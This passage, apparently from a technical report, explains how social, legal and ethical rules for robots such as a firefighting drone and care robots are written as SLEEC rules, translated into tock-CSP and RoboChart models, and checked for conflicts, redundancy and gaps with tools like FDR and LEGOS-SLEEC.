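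A duty without a deadline still restricts what else the drone may do. If a person is near the drone on a cool day, Rule4 requires it to go home, and the process allows no alarm until it does. The drone therefore breaks Rule4 if it sounds its alarm and then flies home, but obeys the rule if it hovers over the person forever, filming. Few people who wrote that rule would want this result. Putting a deadline on every duty, including those in fallbacks and exceptions, fixes the problem.

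### An exception that removes the duty

The dressing robot's rule about falls has two exceptions without a response, and the equations turn each of them into `Skip`:

```
let Monitoring1 = 60 ◀ (SupportCalled → Skip)
    Monitoring2 = Skip
    Monitoring3 = Skip
within 0 ◀ (assentToSupportCalls?a →
       0 ◀ (emergency?e →
       if e == true then Monitoring3
       else if a == false then Monitoring2
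       else Monitoring1))
```

A user who has agreed to calls is therefore entitled to one after a minor fall but not after a dangerous one. Adding a response to each exception gives the rule that Getir Yaman and colleagues intended:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
  unless not assentToSupportCalls
    then not SupportCalled within 1 minutes
  unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
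```

The fault is in the rule, not the equations. A 2023 preprint by Getir Yaman and colleagues translated an exception without a response into a process that kept watching for the trigger and allowed every other event in the rule. The 2025 version uses `Skip` instead, which simply ends the process. The effect is the same because the rule then returns to its Trigger process, where the same events are allowed. Both versions state that such an exception leaves the robot unrestricted.

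The dressing robot's design passed the check against the original rule, but given what that rule requires, passing is no evidence that the robot would call for help in an emergency.

### When the trigger happens twice

People repeat themselves, so a rule's trigger may occur again before the robot has responded to the first one. In the published equations, the Monitoring process blocks the repeated trigger, because it allows only the response and `tock` while a response is pending. A rule could reasonably restart the clock, run a second clock or ignore the repeat instead.

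Suppose a dressed user asks the dressing robot to open the curtains and asks again 20 seconds later. No trace allowed by the curtain rule contains a second request at that point, so if the rule is read literally, the repeated request alone makes the robot break it. The robot's actual design avoids this by accepting a new request only when it is idle, but a robot that kept listening while busy would break the rule.

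The drone's ban on going home has a similar side effect. After one alarm, `Wait(300)` allows nothing but tocks, so it blocks a second alarm as well as the flight home. If the camera restarts during those five minutes and somebody is nearby, Rule2 requires an alarm within two seconds but Rule3 doesn't allow it. The two rules conflict, even though the wording of Rule3 doesn't forbid a second alarm.

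Getir Yaman and colleagues don't discuss repeated triggers, but they say that the automated check of a design uses a loosened version of the rule's process that allows additional events. The tool may therefore accept designs that the equations would reject. A team that expects repeated triggers should try a small example in the tool before relying on either reading.

### Why a process and not a formula

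Rule2 would be shorter as a formula. In first-order logic, which can make statements about all times or some time, it would be:

∀t (CameraStart(t) ∧ personNearby(t) → ∃u (t ≤ u ≤ t + 2 ∧ SoundAlarm(u)))

That is, for every time *t* at which the camera starts with a person nearby, there is a time *u* at most two seconds later at which the alarm sounds. Temporal logic has operators for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), which make it shorter still:

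G (CameraStart ∧ personNearby → F≤2 SoundAlarm)

Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because they needed to check the rules against each other and check a design against the rules. In their view, first-order logic would have worked for comparing rules but not for checking a design by model checking, and temporal logic had the opposite limitation. In tock-CSP, the rules and the design are all processes, so one model checker, FDR, can run two rules together or compare a design with a rule. Engineers can also generate the design's process automatically from a RoboChart diagram.

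This is a good practical argument, but only about which tools are ready to use. The claim is that the other languages lack "immediate support" for one of the jobs. Programs can also test temporal-logic formulas for consistency, and *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) uses logic to check sets of rules. Satisfiability checking means searching for a situation that makes every formula in a set true at once. If there is none, the rules conflict.

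The formulas also avoid some of the surprises above. With both formulas, a repeated trigger causes no problem, and one alarm can satisfy two triggers if it comes soon enough after each. First-order logic can treat time as a number instead of counting ticks, so changing two seconds to two days changes one constant and doesn't add thousands of steps. Temporal logic can express a duty that has no deadline but that the drone still breaks if it never sounds the alarm. "Always, if the camera starts with a person nearby, then eventually the alarm sounds" is false of a run in which the camera starts with a person nearby and the drone then stays silent for ever. A temporal-logic model checker can find such a run by looking for a loop in the design that never reaches the alarm.

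## Checking the rules against each other

Even precisely written rules can contradict each other, and then no design can satisfy them all. Engineers would keep changing the design to satisfy one rule and then the other, perhaps never realising that the fault was in the rules. The people who write the rules therefore check for contradictions first, when they can fix one by editing a line of text.

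### Conflicts between two rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues check rules in pairs. Each rule is already a process in tock-CSP, so their tool runs the two processes in parallel, synchronising them on every event that both rules mention. The pair is free of conflict if every trace *t₁* of the combined process (the events so far) has a continuation *t₂* that contains at least one event other than `tock`, which marks the passing of time.

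The tool skips pairs of rules that share no events, because they can't interfere with each other. Rules can share a measure, such as temperature, without interfering. A third process stores the first reading of each measure and returns it for every later request, so both rules use the same value. Taken literally, this definition keeps each measure fixed after its first reading, so it would miss a conflict that arises only because someone walks up to the drone between one trigger and the next. The researchers' explanation of their running times implies that readings can change in the tool itself, which may make the tool more thorough than the definition.

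For the firefighting drone, the tool finds a conflict between these two rules:

```
RuleA when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25
      then GoHome within 1 minutes
Rule3 when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes
```

RuleA is based on the idea that cool air means no fire, so a drone with a failing battery should go home so it can be used later. Near a fire, it should carry on even if that exhausts the battery. The FDR model checker returns this counterexample: the battery becomes critical, the temperature reads 20 °C, 13 tocks pass, the alarm sounds, and another 47 tocks pass.

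One tock is one second, so the drone has now used up the 60 seconds that RuleA allows. RuleA permits no further tock until the drone goes home, but Rule3 doesn't allow it to go home until 300 tocks after the alarm, which is 313 tocks after the battery became critical. The result is a deadlock, in which nothing can happen, not even the passing of time.

The two rules count as conflicting even though the drone could have avoided the problem by leaving during the first 13 seconds. Under the definition, rules conflict if they can ever lead to a situation where the drone can't obey them all, even if a well-designed drone could avoid that situation. The same two rules also produce a conflict that is much harder to avoid. Suppose the alarm sounds first and the battery becomes critical one minute later. The drone must leave within two minutes of the alarm but may not leave until five minutes after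 it. This conflict occurs whenever the air is cool and the battery becomes critical in the first four minutes after an alarm, and the drone can't choose when its battery runs down. It could avoid the conflict only by never sounding the alarm, but Rule2 requires an alarm whenever the drone starts filming with a person nearby.

### When only time can pass

Rules without deadlines can block each other in a quieter way. RuleC and RuleD both tell the drone what to do when its battery becomes critical:

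| Situation | RuleC | RuleD |
|---|---|---|
| 35 °C or cooler, nobody near | Start the camera | Start the camera |
| 35 °C or cooler, person near | Go home | Sound the alarm |
| Above 35 °C | Sound the alarm | Go home |

Suppose the battery becomes critical at 33 °C with a person nearby. RuleC requires the drone to go home and RuleD requires it to sound the alarm. Neither rule sets a deadline, so time can pass indefinitely and an ordinary deadlock check detects no problem. But while a response is pending, each rule's process blocks the other events that the rule mentions. RuleC therefore blocks the alarm and RuleD blocks the flight home, so the drone can do neither. Getir Yaman and colleagues call this a timed deadlock and run a second check to find it. Above 35 °C, RuleC requires the alarm and RuleD requires the flight home, and the rules block each other again.

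This may not be a real contradiction, since a drone could sound its alarm and then fly home, which might satisfy the experts who wrote the two rules. The conflict comes from the convention that a pending response shuts out the other events in the rule. A warning still seems useful, because two experts who gave opposite instructions for the same situation should probably discuss them.

### Redundant rules

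If two rules share events and don't conflict, one of them may be unnecessary. A rule *r₂* is redundant with respect to *r₁* if *r₂* allows every trace that *r₁* allows. This comparison covers only the events that *r₁* mentions and requires the same readings of its measures. For example, Rule1 is Rule2 without the two-second deadline, so anything that satisfies Rule2 also satisfies Rule1. Rule1 is therefore redundant with respect to Rule2 and can be deleted.

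A redundant rule does the robot no harm, and it may help readers see what the other rules imply. But it adds to the work of checking, and if someone later edits one of the two rules and forgets the other, the two may conflict.

### Checking the whole set at once

Checking in pairs misses any problem that takes three rules to produce. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* gives an example about curtains:

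```
r5 when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
   then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
r6 when OpenCurtainRequest then SignalOpenCurtain unless underDressed
r7 when SignalOpenCurtain then OpenCurtain within 20 minutes
```

Rules r6 and r7 together make r5 redundant, though neither does alone. Under r6, a dressed user's request leads to a signal, and under r7, the signal leads to open curtains within 20 minutes. If the limit in r7 were 40 minutes, r5 would be needed.

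The paper's method, N-Check, translates the whole rule set into first-order logic and passes it to a satisfiability checker. The tool that carries this out is called LEGOS-SLEEC. Checking the whole set doesn't by itself reveal a missing rule, so authors can also state "facts", which assert that some behaviour occurs. A fact may describe a purpose, meaning something the robot must be able to do, or a concern, meaning something it should never do. Most of the checks then ask whether any run makes a list of statements true:

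| Problem | Statements that the checker combines | The problem exists if |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that always leads to conflict | All the rules, plus "this rule's trigger occurs" | No run satisfies them |
| Redundancy | All the other rules, plus "this rule is broken" | No run satisfies them |
| Over-restriction | All the rules, plus a purpose | No run satisfies them |
| Insufficiency | All the rules, plus a concern | Some run satisfies them |

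Over-restriction means that the rules prevent the robot from doing something it is meant to do. Suppose one rule requires a care robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling support. The two rules are compatible, but together they make the robot leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its purpose includes staying with a fallen user for at least 30 minutes, it can't fulfil that purpose.

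Insufficiency means that the rules permit something the authors wanted to prevent. Rule r5 says when the robot must open the curtains and nothing about when it must not. An author worried about privacy could state this concern:

`exists OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed while OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`

If r5 were the only rule, the checker would find a run in which the robot opens the curtains while a person is undressed, without breaking any rule. The next step would be to add a rule that forbids this.

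Many conflicts, which the paper calls situational, arise only in particular circumstances, such as when the drone's battery fails soon after an alarm. They are harder to find because the checker must find a sequence of events after which every possible continuation breaks a rule. N-Check simplifies the search by looking for a moment when a rule requires a response but bans already block that response for the whole time allowed. Every conflict it finds is real, but it misses some. For example, it misses cases where nothing is blocked yet, but a duty already in force will later make the robot do something that triggers a ban on a required response. The paper calls these conflicts transitive and leaves them to future work.

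When no run satisfies the statements, the checker produces a proof of this. LEGOS-SLEEC works backwards through the proof to find which parts of the rules the proof used, and highlights those words for the rule writers. If the rules are insufficient, it shows a run in which the concern comes true.

The two tools interpret some rules differently. In tock-CSP, a response without a deadline may come at any later time. N-Check's logic treats a missing deadline as zero, so the response is due at the instant of the trigger. That logic also lets several events happen at once and allows other events while a response is pending. RuleC and RuleD would not conflict under it, because the drone could sound its alarm and set off for home in the same instant. The redundancy of r5 also depends on treating r6's missing deadline as zero. If the robot could delay its signal indefinitely, r5 would still be needed.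 A team that uses both tools should give every response an explicit deadline.

### What nine rule sets contained

N-Check's developers evaluated it with an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All were co-authors of the paper, but those who wrote the rules had no part in developing the method. They wrote 233 requirements for nine systems, including the ALMI home-care robot, a forest-protection drone, a hospital triage system and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Each system had between 15 and 39 rules. LEGOS-SLEEC took less than a minute per system on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

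The headline figure is 62 issues, but the numbers in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* don't quite agree with each other. Its breakdown by type adds up to 68 genuine issues:

| Problem | Genuine | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that always leads to conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

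A separate count of the issues that the participants repaired comes to 63, and the later *LEGOS-SLEEC* paper gives 40 for the same number of rules. By any of the first three totals, more than half of the problems were gaps, which a tool that looks only for conflicts and redundancies would have missed.

All six spurious findings came from concerns that the participants had worded too broadly. Deciding which findings were spurious took some discussion. In one case, the participants had to settle whether letting patients disconnect their own health sensors was bad behaviour.

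Nobody measured how many problems the tool missed, which would require a rule set whose faults were all known in advance. An earlier tool, AutoCheck, also found no rule that always led to conflict, but the participants had already reviewed their rules by hand, so the most obvious contradictions were probably gone. Transitive conflicts would have gone unnoticed, as would any danger that nobody thought to state as a concern.

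The situational conflicts were easy to overlook because each involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three measures, out of 20 to 33 in the system. About 60% of the repairs added a rule, and another 23% refined an existing one. The participants said starting with the tool would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review.

Feng and colleagues recommend repairing rules that always conflict first, then situational conflicts, then insufficiency and over-restriction, and finally redundancy, because a conflict can hide other problems or be mistaken for them. Suppose one rule requires B whenever A happens and another forbids it. No run that obeys both rules can contain A, so the checker can't find a concern that involves A. A third rule, "when A then C", will also look redundant, and an author who deletes it will need it again once the conflict is fixed.

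The first version of the tool cluttered its explanations with irrelevant measure values. For a conflict in the ALMI rules, it listed 15 values, while the current version lists only the three that matter. When a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tried both versions on different rule sets, each worked faster with the new one. For gaps, the new version also lists existing rules that mention the same events. This helped when the list was short, but a list of nine rules offered little advantage over reading the whole set.

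### Repairing the home-care robot's rules

Calinescu and colleagues use both methods on the ALMI robot, and each method reveals a different fault in R3, the rule about falls. R3 normally requires an emergency call within four minutes of a fall, but forbids the call for four minutes if the user doesn't assent. Another rule, R2, requires the same call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

The pairwise check finds that the two rules conflict. If someone falls and doesn't assent, and the smoke detector then goes off, R2 can require a call that R3 still forbids.

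If the fall happens at minute 0 and the smoke alarm sounds at minute *s*, the call is due by minute *s* + 2 and the ban ends at minute 4. The robot can't obey both rules if *s* + 2 < 4, which means the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall. If it sounds later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time, although few people would want it to wait during a fire.

The paper's table of rules lists the ban as four minutes, but its explanation gives three. A three-minute ban shrinks the window in which the robot can't obey both rules to one minute. The explanation also describes the conflict as arising when the smoke alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, but that is the whole length of the ban, which is longer than this window.

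They repair this by cutting the ban to one minute. This works if the fall comes first, because the ban always ends before the call is due. But by the definition above, the rules can still conflict if the smoke alarm comes first. Suppose the robot hasn't yet called 90 seconds after the alarm sounds, and the user, perhaps hurrying to the kitchen, then falls and refuses a call. R2 requires the call within the next 30 seconds, but the new ban lasts for 60.

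Shortening the ban would not fix this completely, because any ban that begins just before a call is due will block the call. The fall rule needs an exception for smoke, which requires a measure such as `smokeDetected` that the robot can read when someone falls. Calinescu and colleagues sensibly say that the smoke alarm should take priority over the ban when the robot is running, but the rules don't include this priority, so a rule checker can't take it into account.

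The second fault is that R3 treats someone who can't answer like someone who has refused. A person unconscious on the floor can't assent, so R3 forbids the call until the four minutes are over. After that, it allows a call but never requires one. The robot's purpose includes getting help for such a person, so the whole-set check reports this as over-restriction, but only if the purpose is stated with a time limit, such as "calls within four minutes".

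The revised rule combines both repairs. Its exception now bans the robot from calling for one minute if the user is responsive (`userResponsive`, a new measure) but doesn't assent (`not humanAssents`). If the user is unresponsive, the robot must call within four minutes. Engineers must therefore give the robot a way to measure `userResponsive`. For example, it might ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to detect a response.

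The repair reduces the user's autonomy, because the robot now has to respect a clear refusal for only one minute, instead of four, before it may call anyway. Timing is also still a problem, because the robot reads both measures at the instant of the fall. If `userResponsive` is false until the user answers, the exception never applies, and the rule requires a call even for someone who says "no" ten seconds later. Neither the conflict check nor the original purpose would reveal the new problem, but an author could state it as a concern.

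### What the pairwise check found and what it cost

The rules that the five experts wrote for the drone and the dressing robot gave Getir Yaman and colleagues a larger test. They added a few rules of their own, which brought the sets to 17 and 21:

| Robot | Rules before | Conflicting pairs | Redundant pairs | Rules after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting drone | 17 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Dressing robot | 21 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

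In a session of about two hours, the experts reviewed every pair the tool had reported and agreed that all the problems were real. The drone's rules had many redundancies because the drone can do only a few things, so several experts had written much the same rule. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because experts wrote the same rule but used different names for the robot's capabilities. The experts fixed most problems simply, by deleting rules, merging them, or agreeing on names. The researchers and experts also searched by hand for problems the tool had missed, but the paper doesn't report the result, so the study supports the tool's accuracy better than its completeness.

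The experts liked seeing problems one pair of rules at a time, because a long list of rules was overwhelming. This is an advantage of the pairwise method, even though it misses problems that arise only when three rules are combined.

To test how the checks scale, the researchers ran them on 5, 10, 15 and then all 21 of the dressing robot's rules. Of the 210 possible pairs in the full set, only 49 shared any events. The smaller sets had 5, 12 and 32 such pairs. The researchers then repeated the checks with every deadline two, four and eight times as long. They ran everything on the same large server they used for their design checks and stopped any check that took more than six hours.

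| Deadlines | Longest total time for conflict and redundancy checks |
|---|---|
| As the experts wrote them | 2,300 seconds (38 minutes) |
| Twice as long | 5,517 seconds (1 hour 32 minutes) |
| Four times as long | 19,123 seconds (5 hours 19 minutes) |
| Eight times as long | 2,485 seconds (41 minutes), leaving out the set with 49 pairs |

The last figure is low only because it leaves out the largest set, whose redundancy check hit the six-hour limit. Conflict checks were 2 to about 20 times faster than redundancy checks in every set. A conflict check examines one combined process for deadlocks, which FDR does very efficiently, while a redundancy check compares the traces of two processes.

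Longer deadlines require more computation because the model checker counts time one tock at a time. A two-minute deadline takes 120 steps and a 16-minute deadline takes 960. Three yes/no measures can have any of eight combinations of values at each step, so there could be 960 combinations of time and readings for the two-minute deadline and 7,680 for the 16-minute one. If both rules in a pair are counting down, the checker may also have to consider every combination of the two countdowns. Making both countdowns eight times as long gives up to 64 times as many combinations.

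A longer tock reduces the number of steps, but it helps little if one rule allows 30 seconds and another 24 hours. Authors can also specify which combinations of readings are impossible, but they then have to be right about the robot's surroundings. The simplest remedy is to check many pairs in parallel on different computers, since no pair depends on another. N-Check largely avoids the problem because its logic doesn't count tocks. It ran in under a minute on an ordinary laptop, but the rules and checks were different, so the times aren't directly comparable.

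Getir Yaman and colleagues expect most robots to have a few dozen rules. An overnight check is acceptable for a set of that size, but it is less convenient in a meeting where a lawyer and a psychologist want to try a new wording and see immediately whether it works.

### Explaining a conflict in plain language

FDR reports a conflict as a trace. If one rule requires a call within two minutes of a fall and another forbids calling during those two minutes if the emergency level is low, the trace consists of the fall, two readings of the emergency level and a long series of tocks. FDR doesn't explain why the trace stops there, and few lawyers could work that out for themselves.

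*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* presents SLEEC-LLM, which gives a language model the trace, the rules, their tock-CSP translation and a plain-language description of the robot. The model fills in a fixed template by naming the two rules, describing a scenario in which they conflict, classifying the error and proposing two repairs with reasons. The rule writers choose a repair or write their own, then run the checker again to determine whether the conflict is gone.

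In a small trial, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair a set of four rules in which the researchers had planted errors. Each group first worked with SLEEC-LLM on one robot's rules and then without it on the other's:

| Rules | Help | Resolved | Time | Submissions to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI robot | SLEEC-LLM | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
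| Forest drone | SLEEC-LLM | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| ALMI robot | None | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| Forest drone | None | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |

The paper reports a 63% reduction in both the average time and the average number of submissions needed to fix an error. The participants also felt more confident with the tool, though some of its suggestions weren't valid SLEEC syntax. The reduction is large, but it comes from two groups, and both used the tool first. Tiredness may have slowed the unaided work, or practice may have helped it.

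The trial counted a conflict as resolved once the checker stopped reporting it, so deleting either of the conflicting rules would count. If the deleted rule required the robot to call for help, the remaining rules are consistent but the person on the floor is worse off. Authors who accept a suggested repair should therefore rerun the insufficiency check and list the harm that the old rule prevented as a concern.

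## Modelling the control software and translating it automatically

Once the rules agree with one another, engineers need a model of the robot's software to compare them with. Roboticists often sketch their software as a state machine, a diagram of boxes (states) joined by arrows (transitions), but the sketches tend to leave things out. In *RoboChart*, Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) redrew a published sketch of a foraging robot that carries objects to a nest and can hand them to another robot on the way. The sketch didn't show which state the robot starts in or when it gives up waiting for the other robot. Redrawing it also exposed an ambiguity. A robot that has just stored its object but has passed its distance limit could go back for more, or stop and wait to hand over an object it no longer has.

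They redrew it in RoboChart, a diagram language in which every symbol has one exact meaning. RoboChart's state machines are based on those in UML, the software industry's standard family of diagrams, but they leave out the features that make analysis difficult and add features for robots and time.

### The parts of a RoboChart model

The robotic platform represents the physical robot. It lists only what the hardware and its built-in software offer to the control software: variables (such as the distance travelled), operations (such as moving at a given speed) and events (such as meeting an obstacle). The model does not describe how the robot recognises an obstacle.

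State machines describe the behaviour. A controller groups state machines that run in parallel, and a module connects the controllers to the platform to form the complete application. Two machines in the same controller exchange an event at a single instant. Events between controllers can instead wait in a one-value buffer, where a new value overwrites any value that has not yet been read.

A state can have an entry action, an exit action and a "during" action that runs in between. It can also contain a smaller state machine of its own. A transition can have a trigger (an event), a guard (a condition that must be true) and an action. Engineers write time limits directly on the diagram:

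| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `#T` | Reset clock T |
| `since(T)` | Time since the last reset of clock T |
| `sinceEntry(S)` | Time since the machine entered state S |
| `Wait(d)` | Let *d* time units pass |
| `e <{d}` | Event *e* must happen within *d* time units |

### The drone's state machine

Getir Yaman and colleagues model the firefighting drone's software as one small state machine. It starts in the state `Init`, whose entry action reads the wind speed and air temperature and stores them in the variables `wind` and `temp`. Both readings have a deadline of zero, so in the model the sensors respond instantly.

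Two transitions lead out of `Init`. If the battery becomes critical, the machine moves to a final state and ends, without raising `GoHome`. If the wind isn't strong and the temperature is above 35 °C, the machine moves to `Recording`. The drone takes these readings only once, so if it starts up at 30 °C, it stays in `Init` until its battery runs low, however hot the air becomes. A real drone would need to repeat the readings, but the example is deliberately simple.

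The entry action of `Recording` starts the camera. Inside this state, a smaller state machine reads `personNearby` and `batteryCharged` once per time unit, stores the values as `person` and `charged`, and raises `SoundAlarm` if somebody is nearby.

The transition out of `Recording` raises `GoHome`. It requires the event `BatteryCritical`, a reading that the battery is not charged, and `sinceEntry(Recording) > 0`. The time condition ensures that the drone has looked for people at least once before it leaves. But the drone doesn't look again when the battery becomes critical, and the guard doesn't check `person`. The drone therefore flies home in the same way whether or not somebody is nearby, which matters for any rule that distinguishes the two cases.

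### Three models from one diagram

Engineers draw these diagrams in RoboTool, a free editor that also translates them. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses all three models that RoboTool can generate.

The first model, in untimed CSP, records the order of events but not the time between them. Engineers can use it to check whether the software can get stuck, but not to test the drone's two-second alarm rule, because an alarm after one second and an alarm after an hour give the same trace. The second model, in tock-CSP, also records time, and engineers compare this one with SLEEC rules.

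The third translation is for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. RoboChart has a special junction from which the machine takes a random transition, with probabilities that the engineer sets. FDR can establish whether a drone could ever film someone without warning them, and PRISM could estimate how often. If the vision software missed a person in 2% of its readings and the misses were independent, two readings in a row would both fail 0.04% of the time. The misses probably wouldn't be independent, because smoke that hides a person now will still be there a second later. An engineer would therefore have to model the smoke as well. The published drone model contains no probabilities.

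PRISM also assumes that nothing outside the model can affect it. A robot reacts to its surroundings, so the engineer has to include them in the model. In *RoboCertProb*, Ye and Woodcock (2024) present a language for describing these surroundings and for writing queries for PRISM to evaluate. They used it on the control software of two real robots, one that paints industrial products and one that treats plants with ultraviolet light.

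### How a state becomes a process

RoboTool turns each state into a process. Under the translation scheme that Miyazawa and colleagues describe, the drone's `Init` state becomes roughly this:

```
Init = enter?s.Init → (
         0 ◀ (windSpeed?w → set_wind!w → Skip) ;
         0 ◀ (temperature?t → set_temp!t → Skip) ;
         entered.s.Init → (STOP △ Leave) )

Leave = BatteryCritical.t1 →
          exit.Init.Init → exited.Init.Init →
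          enter.Init.Final → entered.Init.Final → Init
        □ internal.t2 →
          exit.Init.Init → exited.Init.Init →
          enter.Init.Recording → entered.Init.Recording → Init
```

The `enter` event activates the state, and `s` records which part of the model sent it. The next two lines are the entry action, which reads each measure at once and sends its value to a separate memory process (`!` sends a value and `?` receives one). The `entered` event marks the end of the entry action. `Init` has no "during" action, so the model then uses `STOP`, a process that does nothing, and △ allows either transition to interrupt it.

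`Leave` contains the two transitions. The second has no trigger in the diagram, so the translation gives it an invisible one called `internal`. After either trigger, the machine leaves `Init` and enters the next state, and the `Init` process restarts and waits to be activated again.

The guard on wind and temperature is missing from this text because it belongs to the memory process, which runs alongside the states:

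```
(wind != strong and temp > 35) & internal.t2 → Memory(wind, temp, …)
```

The symbol `&` allows what follows only if the condition before it, called the guard, is true. The event `internal.t2` can happen only when both processes allow it, so the drone can't start recording while the guard is false.

Another process tracks time by storing the result of the test `sinceEntry(Recording) > 0` in a yes/no variable, which it sets to false when the drone enters `Recording` and to true one tock later.

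Finally, the translation hides the bookkeeping events, such as `enter` and `exited`. This leaves only what is visible to the platform, namely its own events, calls to its operations and changes to its variables. An engineer can then compare the drone's traces with those that a rule allows.

### What the translation saves and what people must still trust

*RoboChart Reference Manual* (Miyazawa, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2019) sets out 90 numbered rules for the untimed translation and 43 more for the timed one. Applying them by hand would be slow even for the drone's diagram, and one wrong synchronisation could remove from the translated model the behaviour that breaks a social, legal or ethical rule. RoboTool reapplies the translation rules whenever the diagram changes, so the model that FDR checks always matches the latest version.

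Users must still trust the translator itself. Miyazawa and colleagues support the case for trusting it much as the SLEEC translator's developers do, with code that closely follows the published rules and a set of worked examples. But this translator is far larger, and it doesn't follow its specification everywhere. The RoboTool manual from RoboStar, the York project behind these tools, has an appendix on where the tool departs from the reference manual, including in what diagrams mean. A team should read that appendix before relying on an unusual feature.

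Ye, Foster and Woodcock (2023) provide some independent evidence in *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees*. They gave RoboChart a second mathematical definition, ran five scenarios on two robots under it, and used FDR to confirm that the CSP models allow all five. Five scenarios are a small sample, but they would probably have revealed an error in the basic rules.

Engineers also have to place some trust in the model checker, and more when a design passes than when it fails. After a failure, an engineer can trace the counterexample through the diagram by hand to see whether it is real, but a pass comes with nothing comparable to inspect.

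The modeller is probably the least reliable part of the process. Ye and Woodcock introduce their language with a robot that flips a coin and steps right on heads. They describe the constant `PI` as the probability of heads, but in the model as they explain it, the robot steps left with probability `PI`. This makes no difference for a fair coin, but with a biased coin, every result about where the robot ends up would have left and right swapped. No translator or model checker could detect the error, because both versions are valid models.

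RoboTool catches some modelling mistakes, but a model can pass all its checks and still not describe the intended robot. The tool enforces rules on how engineers may connect the parts of a diagram. It also generates standard checks for every module, controller and machine, such as whether the software can get stuck or whether two transitions can conflict.

### Choices that can change the verdict

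Because FDR needs a finite set of values for every variable, RoboTool replaces an infinite type, such as the whole numbers, with two or three values unless the engineer decides otherwise. It lists these values in one file, which is worth checking carefully. For example, if none of the permitted temperatures were above 35, the drone could never enter `Recording`, so the camera would never start and every rule triggered by `CameraStart` would pass without being tested.

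The range can be small, though. Suppose the drone's model and rules compare the temperature only with 25 and 35, as most of the examples so far do. Every possible reading is then below 25, above 35 or in between, so the three values 20, 30 and 36 cover every case. Choosing values on each side of every threshold takes much less computation than including every degree, and is just as thorough.

RoboTool also assigns a constant return value to any function that the engineer has left undefined. The foraging robot uses such a function to calculate its distance from the place where it finds objects. If that distance never changes, the robot has either always arrived or never arrived, so the check misses half of its behaviour.

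The time unit affects the drone's modelled behaviour as well as speed, because the drone's machine looks for people once per time unit. If engineers changed the tock from one second to 30 without redrawing the diagram, they would be checking a drone that looks for people twice a minute. A tock of one millisecond would be too fine, turning the five-minute ban on going home into 300,000 tocks.

Engineers must also decide how long each operation takes. By default, a RoboChart operation may take any amount of time and may never finish. This default is cautious, but few robots could meet a deadline under it. In a model of a robot that searches for dangerous chemicals, Miyazawa and colleagues treat changing direction as instantaneous and add a `Wait` afterwards to represent the time the manoeuvre takes. The results then depend on that figure, so a robot that turns more slowly on a wet floor may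 not behave like its model.

A deadline is part of the design when it applies to something the software does itself, but it is an assumption about the world when it applies to something outside the software. The dressing robot's design starts a support call and then requires the event `SupportCalled`, which marks the end of the calling operation, within 60 seconds. Because the model doesn't let time pass beyond that deadline, it contains no run in which a slow phone network delays the event further. A rule that demands a call within a minute therefore can't fail in the model because of poor reception in the user's home, so somebody has to test the phone connection separately.

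The model also records an input only when the software accepts it. The part of the dressing robot that answers curtain requests also handles falls, and after a fall it may wait up to a minute for the support call, accepting no curtain requests in the meantime. A request made during this wait leaves no event in the trace, so the rule's 60 seconds start only when the software accepts the request. From the user's point of view, the robot could be a minute late without breaking the rule. Engineers can avoid this by modelling the request as an event that the software must always accept, though this makes the model larger.

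Otherwise, a CSP model leaves the surroundings almost completely open. The person near the drone may appear and vanish every second, because nothing in the model prevents it. A pass is more valuable as a result, since it covers every pattern of readings within the chosen ranges, but the check can also produce counterexamples that would never occur in a real warehouse. An engineer can rule those out by adding assumptions, each of which then needs a justification. Adding assumptions can also make a question more specific. To find out whether the foraging software could get stuck if the robot never met an obstacle, Miyazawa and colleagues blocked the obstacle event and ran the check again.

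### Matching the model's names to the rules

The checker connects a rule to a design through the names of events and measures, so the names must match exactly. The dressing robot's curtain rule uses `RefuseRequest`, while the published description of its design uses `refuseRequest`. A program that reads CSP treats these as two different events. RoboTool also adds each component's name to its events, so the foraging platform's `obstacle` becomes `ForagingRP_obstacle`, and a person or program has to link the longer name to the one in the rule.

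Getir Yaman and colleagues check a rule only if the design includes every event in the rule. If the trigger were missing, the rule would never apply and would pass automatically, and if the response were missing, the design could never do what the rule requires. A missing measure is less serious, because a rule may depend on a reading that the design never uses.

An event can have the same name in the rules and the state machine but mean different things. In the drone's rules, `CameraStart` means that a human operator turns on the camera. In its state machine, the software starts the camera itself when it enters `Recording`. The check treats these as the same event, so it covers a drone that starts filming on its own, but not an operator who switches the camera on while the drone is still in `Init`, where the software doesn't look for people. The definitions block that accompanies the rules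 could state who or what causes each event, so that a reviewer could compare it with the diagram line by line.

### Models too large to search

Several published RoboChart models are small enough to check almost instantly. Miyazawa and colleagues give these figures for three of them:

| Model | States | Transitions | Time to build the model | Longest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled chemical detector | 70 | 237 | 0.07 s | 0.17 s |
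| Swarm robot that stays with its group | 15 | 46 | 0.16 s | 0.12 s |
| Autonomous chemical detector | 47 | 702 | 0.5 s | 0.06 s |

The state counts are low because FDR first merges states that no observer could tell apart. The counts before merging are often large. According to Ye and colleagues, a version of FDR that runs on a computer cluster can analyse about 10¹² merged states, which correspond to roughly 10²⁰ original ones.

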